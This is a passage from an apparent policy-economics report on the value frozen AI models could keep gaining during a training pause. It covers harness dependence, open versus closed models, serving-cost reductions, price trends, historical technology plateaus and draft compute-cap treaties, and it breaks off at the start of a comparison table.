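Even within programming, gains from fine-tuning may not carry over to other tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) took models fine-tuned on repair work in the SWE-agent harness and tested them on writing individual functions for the Django project. Without a harness, the 32-billion-parameter version did no better than the model it was fine-tuned from. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 24.51 in a harness and 5.85 without one.

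### Models tuned to one harness

The harness used during training can greatly affect how a model performs later. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, took open-weight models that other teams had fine-tuned for software repair and ran them in several harnesses. The table shows pass rates on SWE-bench Verified for two of these models and the models they were fine-tuned from. The teams behind the two fine-tuned models had both collected their training data in a harness called OpenHands.

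| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, tuned from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, tuned from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model lost 29 points when it moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. The model it was fine-tuned from lost 11 points in the same move, so fine-tuning accounts for about 18 of the 29. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode, but mostly because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls. OpenClaw's minimal adapter caused a similar connection fault.

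The fine-tuned models still beat the originals in seven of the eight comparisons, including Nebius in mini-SWE-agent. Unfamiliar harnesses reduced the gain from training, but only SWE-Lego in OpenCode ended up worse than before fine-tuning.

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the problem to planning habits, since harnesses differ in when a model is supposed to plan, act and recover from errors. Training on records in several formats didn't solve it. One model trained that way scored about 50% in OpenHands and Claude Code but 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Fine-tuning a model on 576 successful repairs that each began with an explicit plan worked better. All the records came from Claude Code, yet the model also improved in other harnesses.

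Large general-purpose models seem to depend less on any one harness. DeepSeek's developers ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in eight harness configurations from six families and found that its abilities carried over well between them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a difference.

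Developers can also use training to make a harness unnecessary. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a model on records of its own work in an improved harness, so that it kept the benefit after they removed the harness. Whether this worked depended on the model's size. Engineers could use this step to store existing gains from a harness in the model's weights before they start on new ones.

### Open-weight and closed models in late 2026

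Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so the value of fine-tuning and distillation during a pause depends on how good the open models are. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with two open-weight ones in its September 2026 results. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
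| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 74.2 |
| AutomationBench (office work) | 50.3 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.3 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 36.8 |
| ProgramBench | 37.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 51.8 | 39.9 | 12.6 | 31.2 |

The best open model has caught up with these closed ones on everyday programming and office work, but it remains well behind on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. Kimi K3 is within a point of Opus 5 on the easier version 2.1, but Opus 5 scores four times as high on version 4.0. GLM-5.3 reached 37.9% on version 4.0, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

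Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the gap to the frontier is wider than the table shows. In Liu and Han's experiments, one of these models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 11 to 17 more of the 45 hard tasks than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did in the same harness, and it led by roughly 10 points on the easier tasks.

Open models have often learned from closed ones. Tian and colleagues cite two projects from 2023 that trained small agents on records of GPT-4's work. Shen and colleagues list later programming agents trained with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet as teachers. But a closed teacher is no longer necessary at this level. Shen and colleagues' student, which started from Qwen3-32B and learned from the open-weight GLM-4.6, scored 54.2% in a context window of 64,000 tokens. FrogBoss, which started from the same model but learned from Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 54.6%.

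An open teacher also has practical advantages. Closed providers often hide a model's full reasoning, which Shen and colleagues consider essential for good training data, and they can change or withdraw a model at any time. The final training stage of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used each teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Developers normally need a teacher's weights to get these probabilities, so the 40 teachers probably did not include closed models from other companies, although output from such models could have entered the training data at an earlier stage.

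## Cheaper serving

Engineers can also make a model more valuable by making it cheaper to run, even if its answers don't improve. In the value formula, *c* falls while *p* stays the same.

People who talk about falling AI prices often confuse the serving cost with the price of a score. The serving cost is what it costs to run one particular model, and it's the only one of the two that can fall while the weights stay fixed. The price of a score is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark result, so it falls when a cheaper model replaces an old one. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 answered 33% of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens, and the small model Phi 4 answered 53% correctly in December 2024 at 12 cents per million. The price of GPT-4's score had fallen by a factor of about 300, but GPT-4 itself hadn't become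 300 times cheaper to run.

### What one token costs

A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. With only one user, reading the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic, so memory speed determines the cost.

A model with 30 billion parameters, each stored at 16 bits (two bytes), has 60 gigabytes of weights. A chip that reads 3.35 terabytes a second can read all the weights about 56 times a second. At one token per read, it generates about 56 tokens a second, or roughly 200,000 an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $10.

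If 32 people use the model at once, the chip can read the weights once and compute the next token for all 32. The cost falls to about $0.31 per million tokens. Storing the weights at 8 bits halves the amount to read and lowers the cost to about $5 for one user and $0.16 for 32.

Real costs are higher, partly because the chip also has to read data about each user's conversation. If that comes to half a gigabyte per user, 32 users add 16 gigabytes, and the cost at 16 bits rises from $0.31 to $0.39. Switching the weights to 8 bits then saves about 40% instead of half. The cost of each token also doubles if the chip is idle half the time.

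### How engineers lower the cost

Serving many users together, called batching, raises a chip's total output but makes each user wait longer for each token. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, measured this trade-off in its *InferenceX Articles* (2026). In one configuration, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the chip's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200, so each token cost about 30 times as much. Customers who can wait, such as those running overnight jobs, can get the same answers for much less.

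Providers also save money by reusing earlier computation. A model produces intermediate results for every token it processes, and the server can keep them in memory between calls. This helps agents most, because their harness resends the whole conversation with every call.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded sessions of programming agents on different servers. With the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. A server running 384 sessions at once on Nvidia's B300 chips got 91% of what it needed from the chips' own memory. On the B200, which has less memory, the figure was 73% with about half as many sessions, although ordinary server memory supplied nearly 20% more. To reuse results, the server also has to send each conversation back to the chip that holds them. In one unsuitable set-up with another model,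 only 28.8% was reused when 96% could have been.

Lower precision makes serving cheaper because numbers stored in fewer bits take less time to read and leave more memory for conversations. According to *Leading inference providers cut AI costs by up to 10x* (2026), the hosting company DeepInfra cut the cost of running one model from 20 cents per million tokens to 10 by moving to newer Nvidia chips, then to 5 by using 4-bit numbers. Lowering precision rounds the model's weights, which can make answers worse if the rounding is too coarse. A model that already runs at 4 bits has little precision left to give up, so engineers can't repeat this saving for long.

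Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to draft the next few tokens. The large model checks the whole draft in one pass over its weights, keeps everything before the first token it rejects, and adds one token of its own. If the draft has four tokens and the large model accepts each with a probability of 80%, one pass produces on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens

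instead of one. With the right acceptance rule, the answers are statistically the same as those the large model would write alone. The saving shrinks when the chip is serving many users, because checking drafts takes up arithmetic capacity that the other users need.

Engineers also rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. Conventional software runs thousands of them in sequence, and the chip loses time whenever one ends and the next begins. SemiAnalysis calculates that a server with eight B200 chips has enough memory speed to generate about 3,000 tokens a second for a single user of GLM-5, but real systems are far slower. TileRT, which combines all the model's operations in one continuous kernel, reached 340 tokens a second, three times the best result for conventional software at the same precision. It serves only one user at a time, so it improves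 speed more than cost.

Adapting TileRT to each new model design also takes considerable work, and GLM-5.1 was already a generation old when SemiAnalysis published the test. Engineers would have more reason to do this work during a pause, because each model would stay in use longer.

Software can cut costs quickly after a model's release. Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia says software cuts DeepSeek V4 token costs fivefold*, reports that Nvidia made the model up to five times cheaper to run on its own chips in about a month. SemiAnalysis recorded a hundredfold improvement in the same model's performance within 26 days, probably because the first version of the software was so poor. Costs can then keep falling more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as 56% cheaper to run on B300 chips than in a test on 2 October 2026, and 40% cheaper on an AMD chip than on 12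 October.

### What newer chips add

*InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes software as improving continuously, while new chips bring a jump in performance about once a year. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running the same open-weight model on two generations of Nvidia chips. At the lowest of three speeds, a million tokens cost $0.59 on the older H100 and $0.082 on the GB200, a sevenfold difference. At the highest speed, they cost $2.18 and $0.11, about a twentyfold difference. The GB200 costs more per hour ($1.86 against $1.17) but produces far more tokens.

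Quilici and colleagues found a similar gap with Qwen3.5, which delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar on the B300 as on the H100. The B300 ran the model at 4 bits, so part of the gain comes from lower precision.

Newer chips seem to be improving faster at running agents than at arithmetic in general. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity. These figures include sales of additional chips, so they measure supply, not cost per token.

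Owners can also keep their chips busier. SemiAnalysis points out that an operator can switch general-purpose chips between fast and slow services from hour to hour as demand changes. Chips built only for speed may sit idle when few customers want to pay for it.

### The falling price of a score

Epoch AI took scores that well-known models had achieved on six benchmarks and tracked the lowest price of a model that matched each score. It fitted a trend to the logarithm of that price. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score, and by a factor of 40 a year for GPT-4's score on the science questions. The fastest declines all happened within the most recent year, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

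Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied each model's lowest price per token by the number of tokens it used. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted the equation

log(cost) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + *β*₂*t*

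where *s* is the score and *t* is time in years. The coefficient *β*₂ gives the yearly change in cost for a fixed score. They summarise the result as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year.

To separate the causes of falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the same trend to open-weight models alone. Any company can host these models, so competition should already keep their prices close to cost, and any further fall should reflect technical progress. The researchers then divided out the improvement in hardware, whose cost for a given performance falls by about 30% a year, and attributed the rest to algorithms.

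| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (ratio of the two rows above) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The last three factors multiply to roughly the first. All are uncertain. For example, the 90% interval for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond is 2.2 to 9.6. The SWE-bench Verified estimate of 4.7 uses only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

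"Algorithms" here includes much more than serving. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues distinguished between methods that let a model reach the same quality with fewer active parameters and methods that make each parameter cheaper to run. Distillation and better model designs reduce the number of active parameters needed, but require new weights. Speculative decoding and reuse of stored computation lower the cost per parameter and work on existing models.

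### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's figures are prices per token. A reasoning model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use because it writes so many of them, and the cost of running a whole benchmark includes this effect. Epoch AI's data also go back to GPT-3 in 2021, so they include the steep price cuts of the market's first years, which Gundlach and colleagues' data don't cover.

How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, and by a factor of 1.7 among those with the lowest. The price of a given score tends to fall fastest soon after the first model reaches it, when few competitors can match that model.

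Estimates of the price decline are lower when they cover the whole market instead of only the cheapest models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the yearly decline on GPQA Diamond dropped from a factor of 5.3 to 3.8. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 listed prices to estimate the average price for a fixed level of capability, which fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gave more weight to heavily used models and found a fall of 71% a year, a factor of 3.4, from early 2024 to October 2026. Buyers who always switch to the cheapest adequate model save more than either figure suggests. Zhu cites a newer Epoch AI estimate that, for these buyers, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13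 a year since 2023.

The price decline may have slowed in 2026. Zhu's index shows no decline from January to July, although its uncertainty range includes a fall of up to 17%. Half of the decline over the full period came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Prices for existing models barely changed in those months.

### The price of one model over time

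Zhu also tracked the price of each existing model from month to month and found that these prices fell by only 7% a year. Zhang and colleagues found that prices fell by 14% a year when they counted every model equally, but rose by about 11% when they weighted models by use.

The prices of individual open-weight models have changed very unevenly. In Epoch AI's data, the price of Llama 2-7B fell from 20 cents per million tokens in December 2023 to 13 cents the following April, and Llama 2-13B fell from 35 cents to 22. DeepSeek's prices swung much more in 2026. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the company cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% at the start of June, then raised it at the end of August to 3.6 times the reduced price, about 10% below its level before the cut. The price of V4 Flash almost quadrupled that same week, when a promotional launch price ended.

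The SemiAnalysis and Nvidia results show that V4 had become much cheaper to run by then. A model's price is therefore a poor guide to its serving cost over a few months, because the seller can keep any savings as profit or sell below cost for a while to attract customers.

Buyers of open-weight models can often find a lower price from a company other than the developer. Across 43 such models, Zhang and colleagues found that the developer typically charged about 3.7 times as much as the cheapest other company hosting the same weights. But the cheapest host may offer a worse service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that buyers should treat each host's version as a separate product, because speed, reliability and maximum input length can all differ.

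### More tokens per task

Cheaper tokens don't always make a task cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running GPQA Diamond on newly released models had risen, even though the price of reaching any given score had fallen sharply. The cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same on average, but reached thousands of dollars for some models. Newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

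Agents use still more tokens. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarises a talk on AI costs, puts a typical task at 20 to 100 turns. Some of this growth comes from giving agents harder work, which often takes more steps, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* In those cases, users may get a more valuable result for the higher bill.

Token use can also grow while the model and the tasks stay the same. Over the 35 Qwen Code releases, it rose by about 70% with no clear improvement in results. The price per token would have to fall by 41% to keep the cost per task constant, which would take about seven years at the 7% yearly decline that Zhu measured for existing models. The real bill would rise less than the token count, because much of the extra input is repeated text, which costs less.

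Nobody yet has good evidence on how the price of a completed task changes over time. Zhu tried to measure it but had token counts from only one date, in summer 2026, and the results are compatible with either a rise or a fall.

### How much of the fall needs no new model

Yearly price factors multiply, so their shares of the decline have to be calculated from logarithms. If the price of reaching a given score falls tenfold in a year and the cost of running existing models halves, the lower running cost accounts for log 2/log 10, or about 30%, of the fall. The table applies this calculation to the estimates above.

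| Evidence | Yearly fall without new models | Total yearly fall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| List prices, Zhu | 7% | 40% | 14% |
| List prices, Zhang and colleagues | 14% | 71% | 12% |
| Hardware only, Gundlach and colleagues | 30% | 81–91% | 15–21% |
| Hardware and half of the algorithmic gain | 61% | 81–91% | 39–56% |

The list-price estimates are probably too low for a pause, because companies have little reason to cut the price of a model that customers are about to abandon and can keep the savings from cheaper serving. The estimates are also imprecise. The interval for Zhu's share runs from 3% to 63%, and the share disappears if Zhang and colleagues' models are weighted by use, because the prices of existing models rose.

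The last row assumes that half of the algorithmic gain comes from better serving. That share is a guess and may be too high, since distillation and better model designs have contributed much of the gain. But the hardware figure of 30% a year may be too low for language models. The H100 and GB200 came out about two years apart, and a sevenfold saving over that time is a fall in cost of more than 60% a year.

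The share is therefore probably between an eighth and a half, and a quarter is a reasonable central estimate. If the price of a given score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a quarter of that decline, measured on a log scale, would cut the cost of running existing models by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 each year. After three years, they would cost between a third and a sixth as much to run.

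This rate of decline depends on new chips continuing to arrive, so a pause that also banned chip research would slow it. Savings from lower precision would run out, and the sellers of the best closed models might keep their prices high if no new rivals undercut them. A pause that still allowed companies to distil large models into small ones would preserve more of the decline, because cheap new models have driven much of it.

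## Earlier technologies whose core stopped improving

The evidence on AI systems covers only a few years, and developers kept releasing new models during that time. Older technologies have longer records, and in several cases a central measure of performance stopped rising while people kept using and developing the technology for decades.

### The theory of general-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it is used in many industries, has plenty of room to improve and leads to further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who published the standard theory in 1995, described such technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999). For example, an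 electric motor does little for a factory until someone designs machines and buildings around it.

In the theory, some companies improve the core, such as motors and power stations, and others develop uses for it. A better core makes developing uses more profitable, and more uses enlarge the market for a better core. Both groups tend to invest too little, because neither collects the benefit it creates for the other.

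An invented example shows what happens when one side stops. Let *z* be the quality of the core and *T* the effort a firm has put into applying it. Suppose that the firm's net benefit is

*W* = *zT* − *T*²/2

where the last term is the cost of the effort. The firm does best with *T* = *z*, which gives a benefit of *z*²/2. If *z* is 1 and the firm has only reached *T* = 0.5, its benefit is 0.375. With the core frozen, the firm can keep developing uses until *T* = 1 and the benefit is 0.5, a third more than before. If the core had doubled in quality, the firm would have doubled its best effort too, and the benefit would have reached 2. If the firm had stopped at *T* = 0.5 while the core doubled, the benefit would have been 0.875.

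A technology whose core has stopped improving can therefore keep gaining value as long as its uses lag behind what the core can do. New users can also add to the total value. The theory gives no general figure for the size of this lag, so it can't be used to predict whether the gains will last two years or forty.

When firms no longer expect the core to improve, they lose one reason to develop uses early, which is to be ready for the next improvement. But the uses they do develop stay up to date for longer, so they have more time to earn back the cost.

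### Electric motors in factories

The best-known study of delayed gains is economic historian Paul David's 1990 account of how American factories adopted electricity. By 1990, computers had spread widely without a visible rise in productivity, and David argued that the gains from electricity had been similarly delayed.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned metal shafts hanging from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

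Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Owners began by replacing the steam engine with a motor and keeping the shafts that carried power to the machines, so in some textile mills one motor drove more than a thousand looms. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine had one. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use a lighter single-storey building, and change one department without shutting down the rest.

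The change took about forty years. These figures come from David and Wright and from David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*:

| Year | Electric motors' share of mechanical power in US factories |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors on individual machines, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 article.

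Electricity was only one cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited the new factories. Factory owners had waited to electrify because many of their old plants still worked and replacing them early would have lost money.

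The core technology was still improving throughout this period. David cites an estimate that the real price of electric power fell by 7% a year between 1899 and 1948, which would leave it at about 3% of its starting level. Power companies built larger stations and wider networks, and the shift to electricity sped up only after electricity rates fell substantially during the First World War. The case shows that people can take decades to learn to use a new technology, but not that productivity keeps growing after the technology stops improving.

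### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. The slides *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Chen, 2025) compare Apple computers sold at similar prices. The Apple II of 1977 ran at 1 MHz and the Power Macintosh G5 of 2004 at 1.8 GHz, an 1,800-fold increase in 27 years. Clock speeds then nearly stopped rising. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004, and its fastest in 2024 could briefly reach 6.2 GHz. At the earlier pace, clock speed would have grown about 250-fold over those 20 years.

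Heat was the obstacle to making chips faster. According to slides from the National Research Council (2011), engineers used to lower the voltage whenever they shrank transistors. Halving a transistor's dimensions let four times as many fit in the same area, but each used a quarter of the power, so the chip got no hotter. But transistors need a minimum voltage to switch reliably. Once engineers got close to that minimum, they could lower the voltage little further, and faster chips would have overheated.

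Manufacturers put several processing cores on each chip instead. By 2011, one of Intel's desktop chips had six cores running at 3.3 GHz. Programs that couldn't divide their work among cores gained much less. Processor performance improved by about 12% a year after 2011 and more recently by 3% to 4%, according to lecture slides from Simon Fraser University. At the recent rate, performance takes about twenty years to double. It used to take 18 months, according to *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017).

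In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues asked how much faster programs could run on existing chips if the software were better. A simple Python program that multiplies two large tables of numbers took about seven hours. After they rewrote it, it took 0.41 seconds, a speed-up that Hennessy (2020) gives as 63,000 times.

A related course at MIT uses the same example with slightly different timings. Chen's slides and those of FastCode, a group that teaches software performance, list the steps on one server with 18 cores:

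| Version of the program | Seconds | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| Calculations reordered to suit the memory | 178 | 118 |
| Automatic optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 385 |
| Work shared among the cores | 3.04 | 6,921 |
| Work divided into smaller blocks | 1.30 | 16,197 |
| Several numbers processed at once | 0.70 | 30,272 |
| Those instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 |

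Sharing the work among the cores accounted for a factor of 18 in the speedup, and the other changes together accounted for a factor of nearly 3,000. Reordering the calculations alone made the program 6.5 times faster. The arithmetic stayed the same, but the processor could now find most of the numbers in a small, fast memory nearby.

The original Python program ran at less than a thousandth of 1% of the server's maximum speed, and the final version ran at about 42%, so further rewriting with the same method could make it at most 2.4 times faster. The original program was also an unusually poor starting point. A professional library from Intel already did the calculation in 0.41 seconds, so a programmer who used it would have had little to gain. Leiserson and colleagues expect software gains in general to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and to shrink over time.

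A new method can get past such a limit by needing less arithmetic. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) describes this for Poisson's equation, which physicists use to calculate electric and gravitational fields. On a grid with *n* points along each side, the work grows as *n*⁷ with an early method and as *n*³ with the best later ones. This reduces the work by a factor of roughly *n*⁴, or about 16 million for *n* = 64. Chips improved by the same factor over an equivalent period, about 36 years at one doubling every 18 months. Faster chips also made larger grids practical, and the better method saves more work on those.

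Programs had so much room for improvement partly because hardware had improved so quickly. Developers could add features and rely on the next chip to make up for the slower code. David quotes Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, who joked in 1995 that software is a gas that "expands to fill its container". Something similar may be happening with AI agents, since token use has risen across Qwen Code releases.

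Gains in individual programs didn't keep the whole economy growing at its earlier pace. US labour productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004 and about half as fast over the next fifteen years. The economist John Fernald traced much of the slowdown to industries that produce information technology or use it heavily. Slower growth in clock speed may have contributed, but businesses may also have finished the easiest reorganisations by then.

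### Jet airliners

The Boeing 707 entered service in 1958 and cruised at roughly 900 km/h. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, cruises at about the same speed. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster burns much more fuel. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it carried only about 100 passengers and used several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary airliner.

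Manufacturers made airliners larger, safer and cheaper to run. The Boeing 747 of 1970 had more than twice as many seats as the 707. Newer engines move more air at a lower speed, so they burn less fuel for the same thrust. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimates that the average fuel use of new airliners fell by 45% between 1968 and 2014, or 1.3% a year. Fatal accidents fell from several per million flights around 1970 to fewer than one in the 2010s.

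The number of passengers grew far more than any of these technical measures, from about 310 million in 1970 to 4.4 billion in 2019. Engineering explains only part of this growth, because rising incomes and the end of government control over fares also contributed. Still, the technology came to serve about fourteen times as many passengers after its best-known measure had stopped improving.

### Games for fixed consoles

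A games console is closer to a model with fixed weights, because its maker keeps the main hardware's performance the same for years so that every game runs on every machine. Nintendo released the Famicom, known elsewhere as the Nintendo Entertainment System, in Japan in 1983. Its processor ran at 1.79 MHz for as long as Nintendo made the console.

*Donkey Kong*, one of the first games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, took up 24 kilobytes. *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) took up 40, *Super Mario Bros. 3* (1988) took up 384, and *Kirby's Adventure* (1993) took up 768. The later games had more levels and more varied graphics, and *Kirby's Adventure* also let players save their progress. The 32-fold increase in size shows how much more developers fit into one game over ten years, although it doesn't measure how much better the games became.

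They did this partly by adding hardware outside the console. The processor could access only 32 kilobytes of a game's program at a time, so makers put extra chips in the cartridges to switch between sections of a larger program, much as retrieval brings selected passages into a model's context window. Programmers also learned to get more from the console itself, but no common measure separates the gains from better programming from those of the added hardware.

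Consoles can also become cheaper while their performance stays the same. Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in the United States at $299 in 2000 and sold it for $99 by 2009, after redesigning it with fewer and cheaper parts. Sony had sold more than 150 million when it stopped making the console around the end of 2012.

Nobody knows how much more developers could have done with these machines. Nintendo released a more powerful successor to the Famicom in 1990, and most developers soon moved to it.

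### What carries over to AI models

These cases suggest that a frozen AI model would keep gaining value for some years. Much of the gain from motors came from rearranging factories, and much of the growth in air travel came from carrying more people on similar aircraft. Companies that have only added a chatbot to their existing routines are like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with a motor without changing the layout. These companies could reorganise their work without a better model.

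The matrix example also fits the plateaus in coding harnesses. Fixing an inefficient program can bring enormous gains, but they end as the program approaches the machine's limit. The Poisson equation example shows how a new method can reduce the work the machine has to do. Research on AI could produce both kinds of gain, but the historical cases don't show in what proportion.

However, none of these technologies stopped improving entirely. Transistors kept shrinking after clock speeds levelled off, and engineers used the extra transistors to add cores. Aircraft engines and materials also kept improving. Only the consoles had nearly fixed hardware, and even they gained new chips in their cartridges. A model's weights affect almost everything it does, so freezing them might restrict an AI system more than a fixed cruising speed restricts an airline. But a pause in frontier training could still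 allow AI chips, tools and smaller models to improve.

The choice of cases also favours an optimistic answer. Airliners and processors are familiar because they stayed useful, while people forget many of the technologies that stalled and disappeared. David gives the example of the dedicated word processor, which offices bought in the 1970s to produce contracts and forms. Personal computers displaced it within a few years in the mid-1980s because buyers saw them as more flexible and easier to upgrade. The usual definition of a general-purpose technology adds to this bias, since the first requirement in the version David and Wright cite is a wide scope for improvement, which excludes anything that stalled early.

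A word processor lost its market because a better alternative arrived. An AI model would be less likely to lose its market this way during a pause that covered every leading developer. If the pause covered only some countries, models from elsewhere could replace it.

A legal halt also differs from a physical limit. No chip company could escape the heat problem by moving abroad, and each had a strong reason to find another way forward. Under a legal halt, people know that better models are possible, and customers who expect the rule to end soon may put off reorganising their work, as factory owners did while their old plants still ran. Developers may also concentrate on whatever the rule doesn't cover.

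In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. NASA later designed the experimental X-59 aircraft to produce a quieter sonic boom, in the hope of replacing the speed limit with a noise limit. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban. The ban was only one reason airliners stayed slow, and the physical obstacles to cheap supersonic travel remained.

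### Economists on the comparison with AI

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson apply the electricity comparison to AI most directly. They argue that companies first have to spend heavily on new procedures, training and data. Official statistics don't count most of this spending as investment, so measured productivity can fall at first and rise later, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a commentary published after David's death in 2023, also connects his account to current AI. Both comparisons concern a delay that occurs while the core technology is still improving.

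An objection to David's original comparison of computers with electricity may be stronger for AI. The economist Jack Triplett pointed out that computers were getting cheaper far faster than electricity had, and concluded that the timing of one was a poor guide to the timing of the other. David replied that the real price of computer services had fallen by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, close to the long-run rate for electricity. That reply doesn't work for AI, because the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling much faster. A pause would slow that decline, which might make electricity a better guide than it is now.

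Robert Gordon rejected the comparison between computers and the great inventions of the past in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000). He found no acceleration in underlying productivity growth in the 88% of the US economy outside durable manufacturing. He also argued that each further increase in a computer's speed and memory was worth less to users than the last. If the same is true of AI, users would lose relatively little from a pause in frontier training, because existing models would already support the most valuable uses. Such diminishing returns are plausible for routine writing but much less so for scientific research, where harder problems can be worth more than easy ones.

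Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity is close to a calculation for AI whose core has stopped improving. He assumed that within ten years AI would profitably take over or assist with tasks making up about 4.6% of the economy, and would cut their total cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.66% rise in productivity over the decade. He based the cost savings on experiments with early chatbots, and today's agents can do many tasks that those systems could not. If AI could cut costs by 30% on a fifth of all tasks, the same calculation would give 6%.

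## What a training cap would permit

The wording of the rule would determine how much of this work could continue during a pause. No government has yet capped the size of training runs, but several organisations have drafted caps. California, New York and the European Union have laws that impose extra duties for some models based on their training compute.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty that would limit the compute used for training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning large models themselves, including those already in use. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) suggested regulating how American AI companies divide their chips between developing models and serving customers.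 Its strictest option would reserve all the chips for serving customers.

| Activity | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | AI Futures Project, strictest option |
|---|---|---|---|
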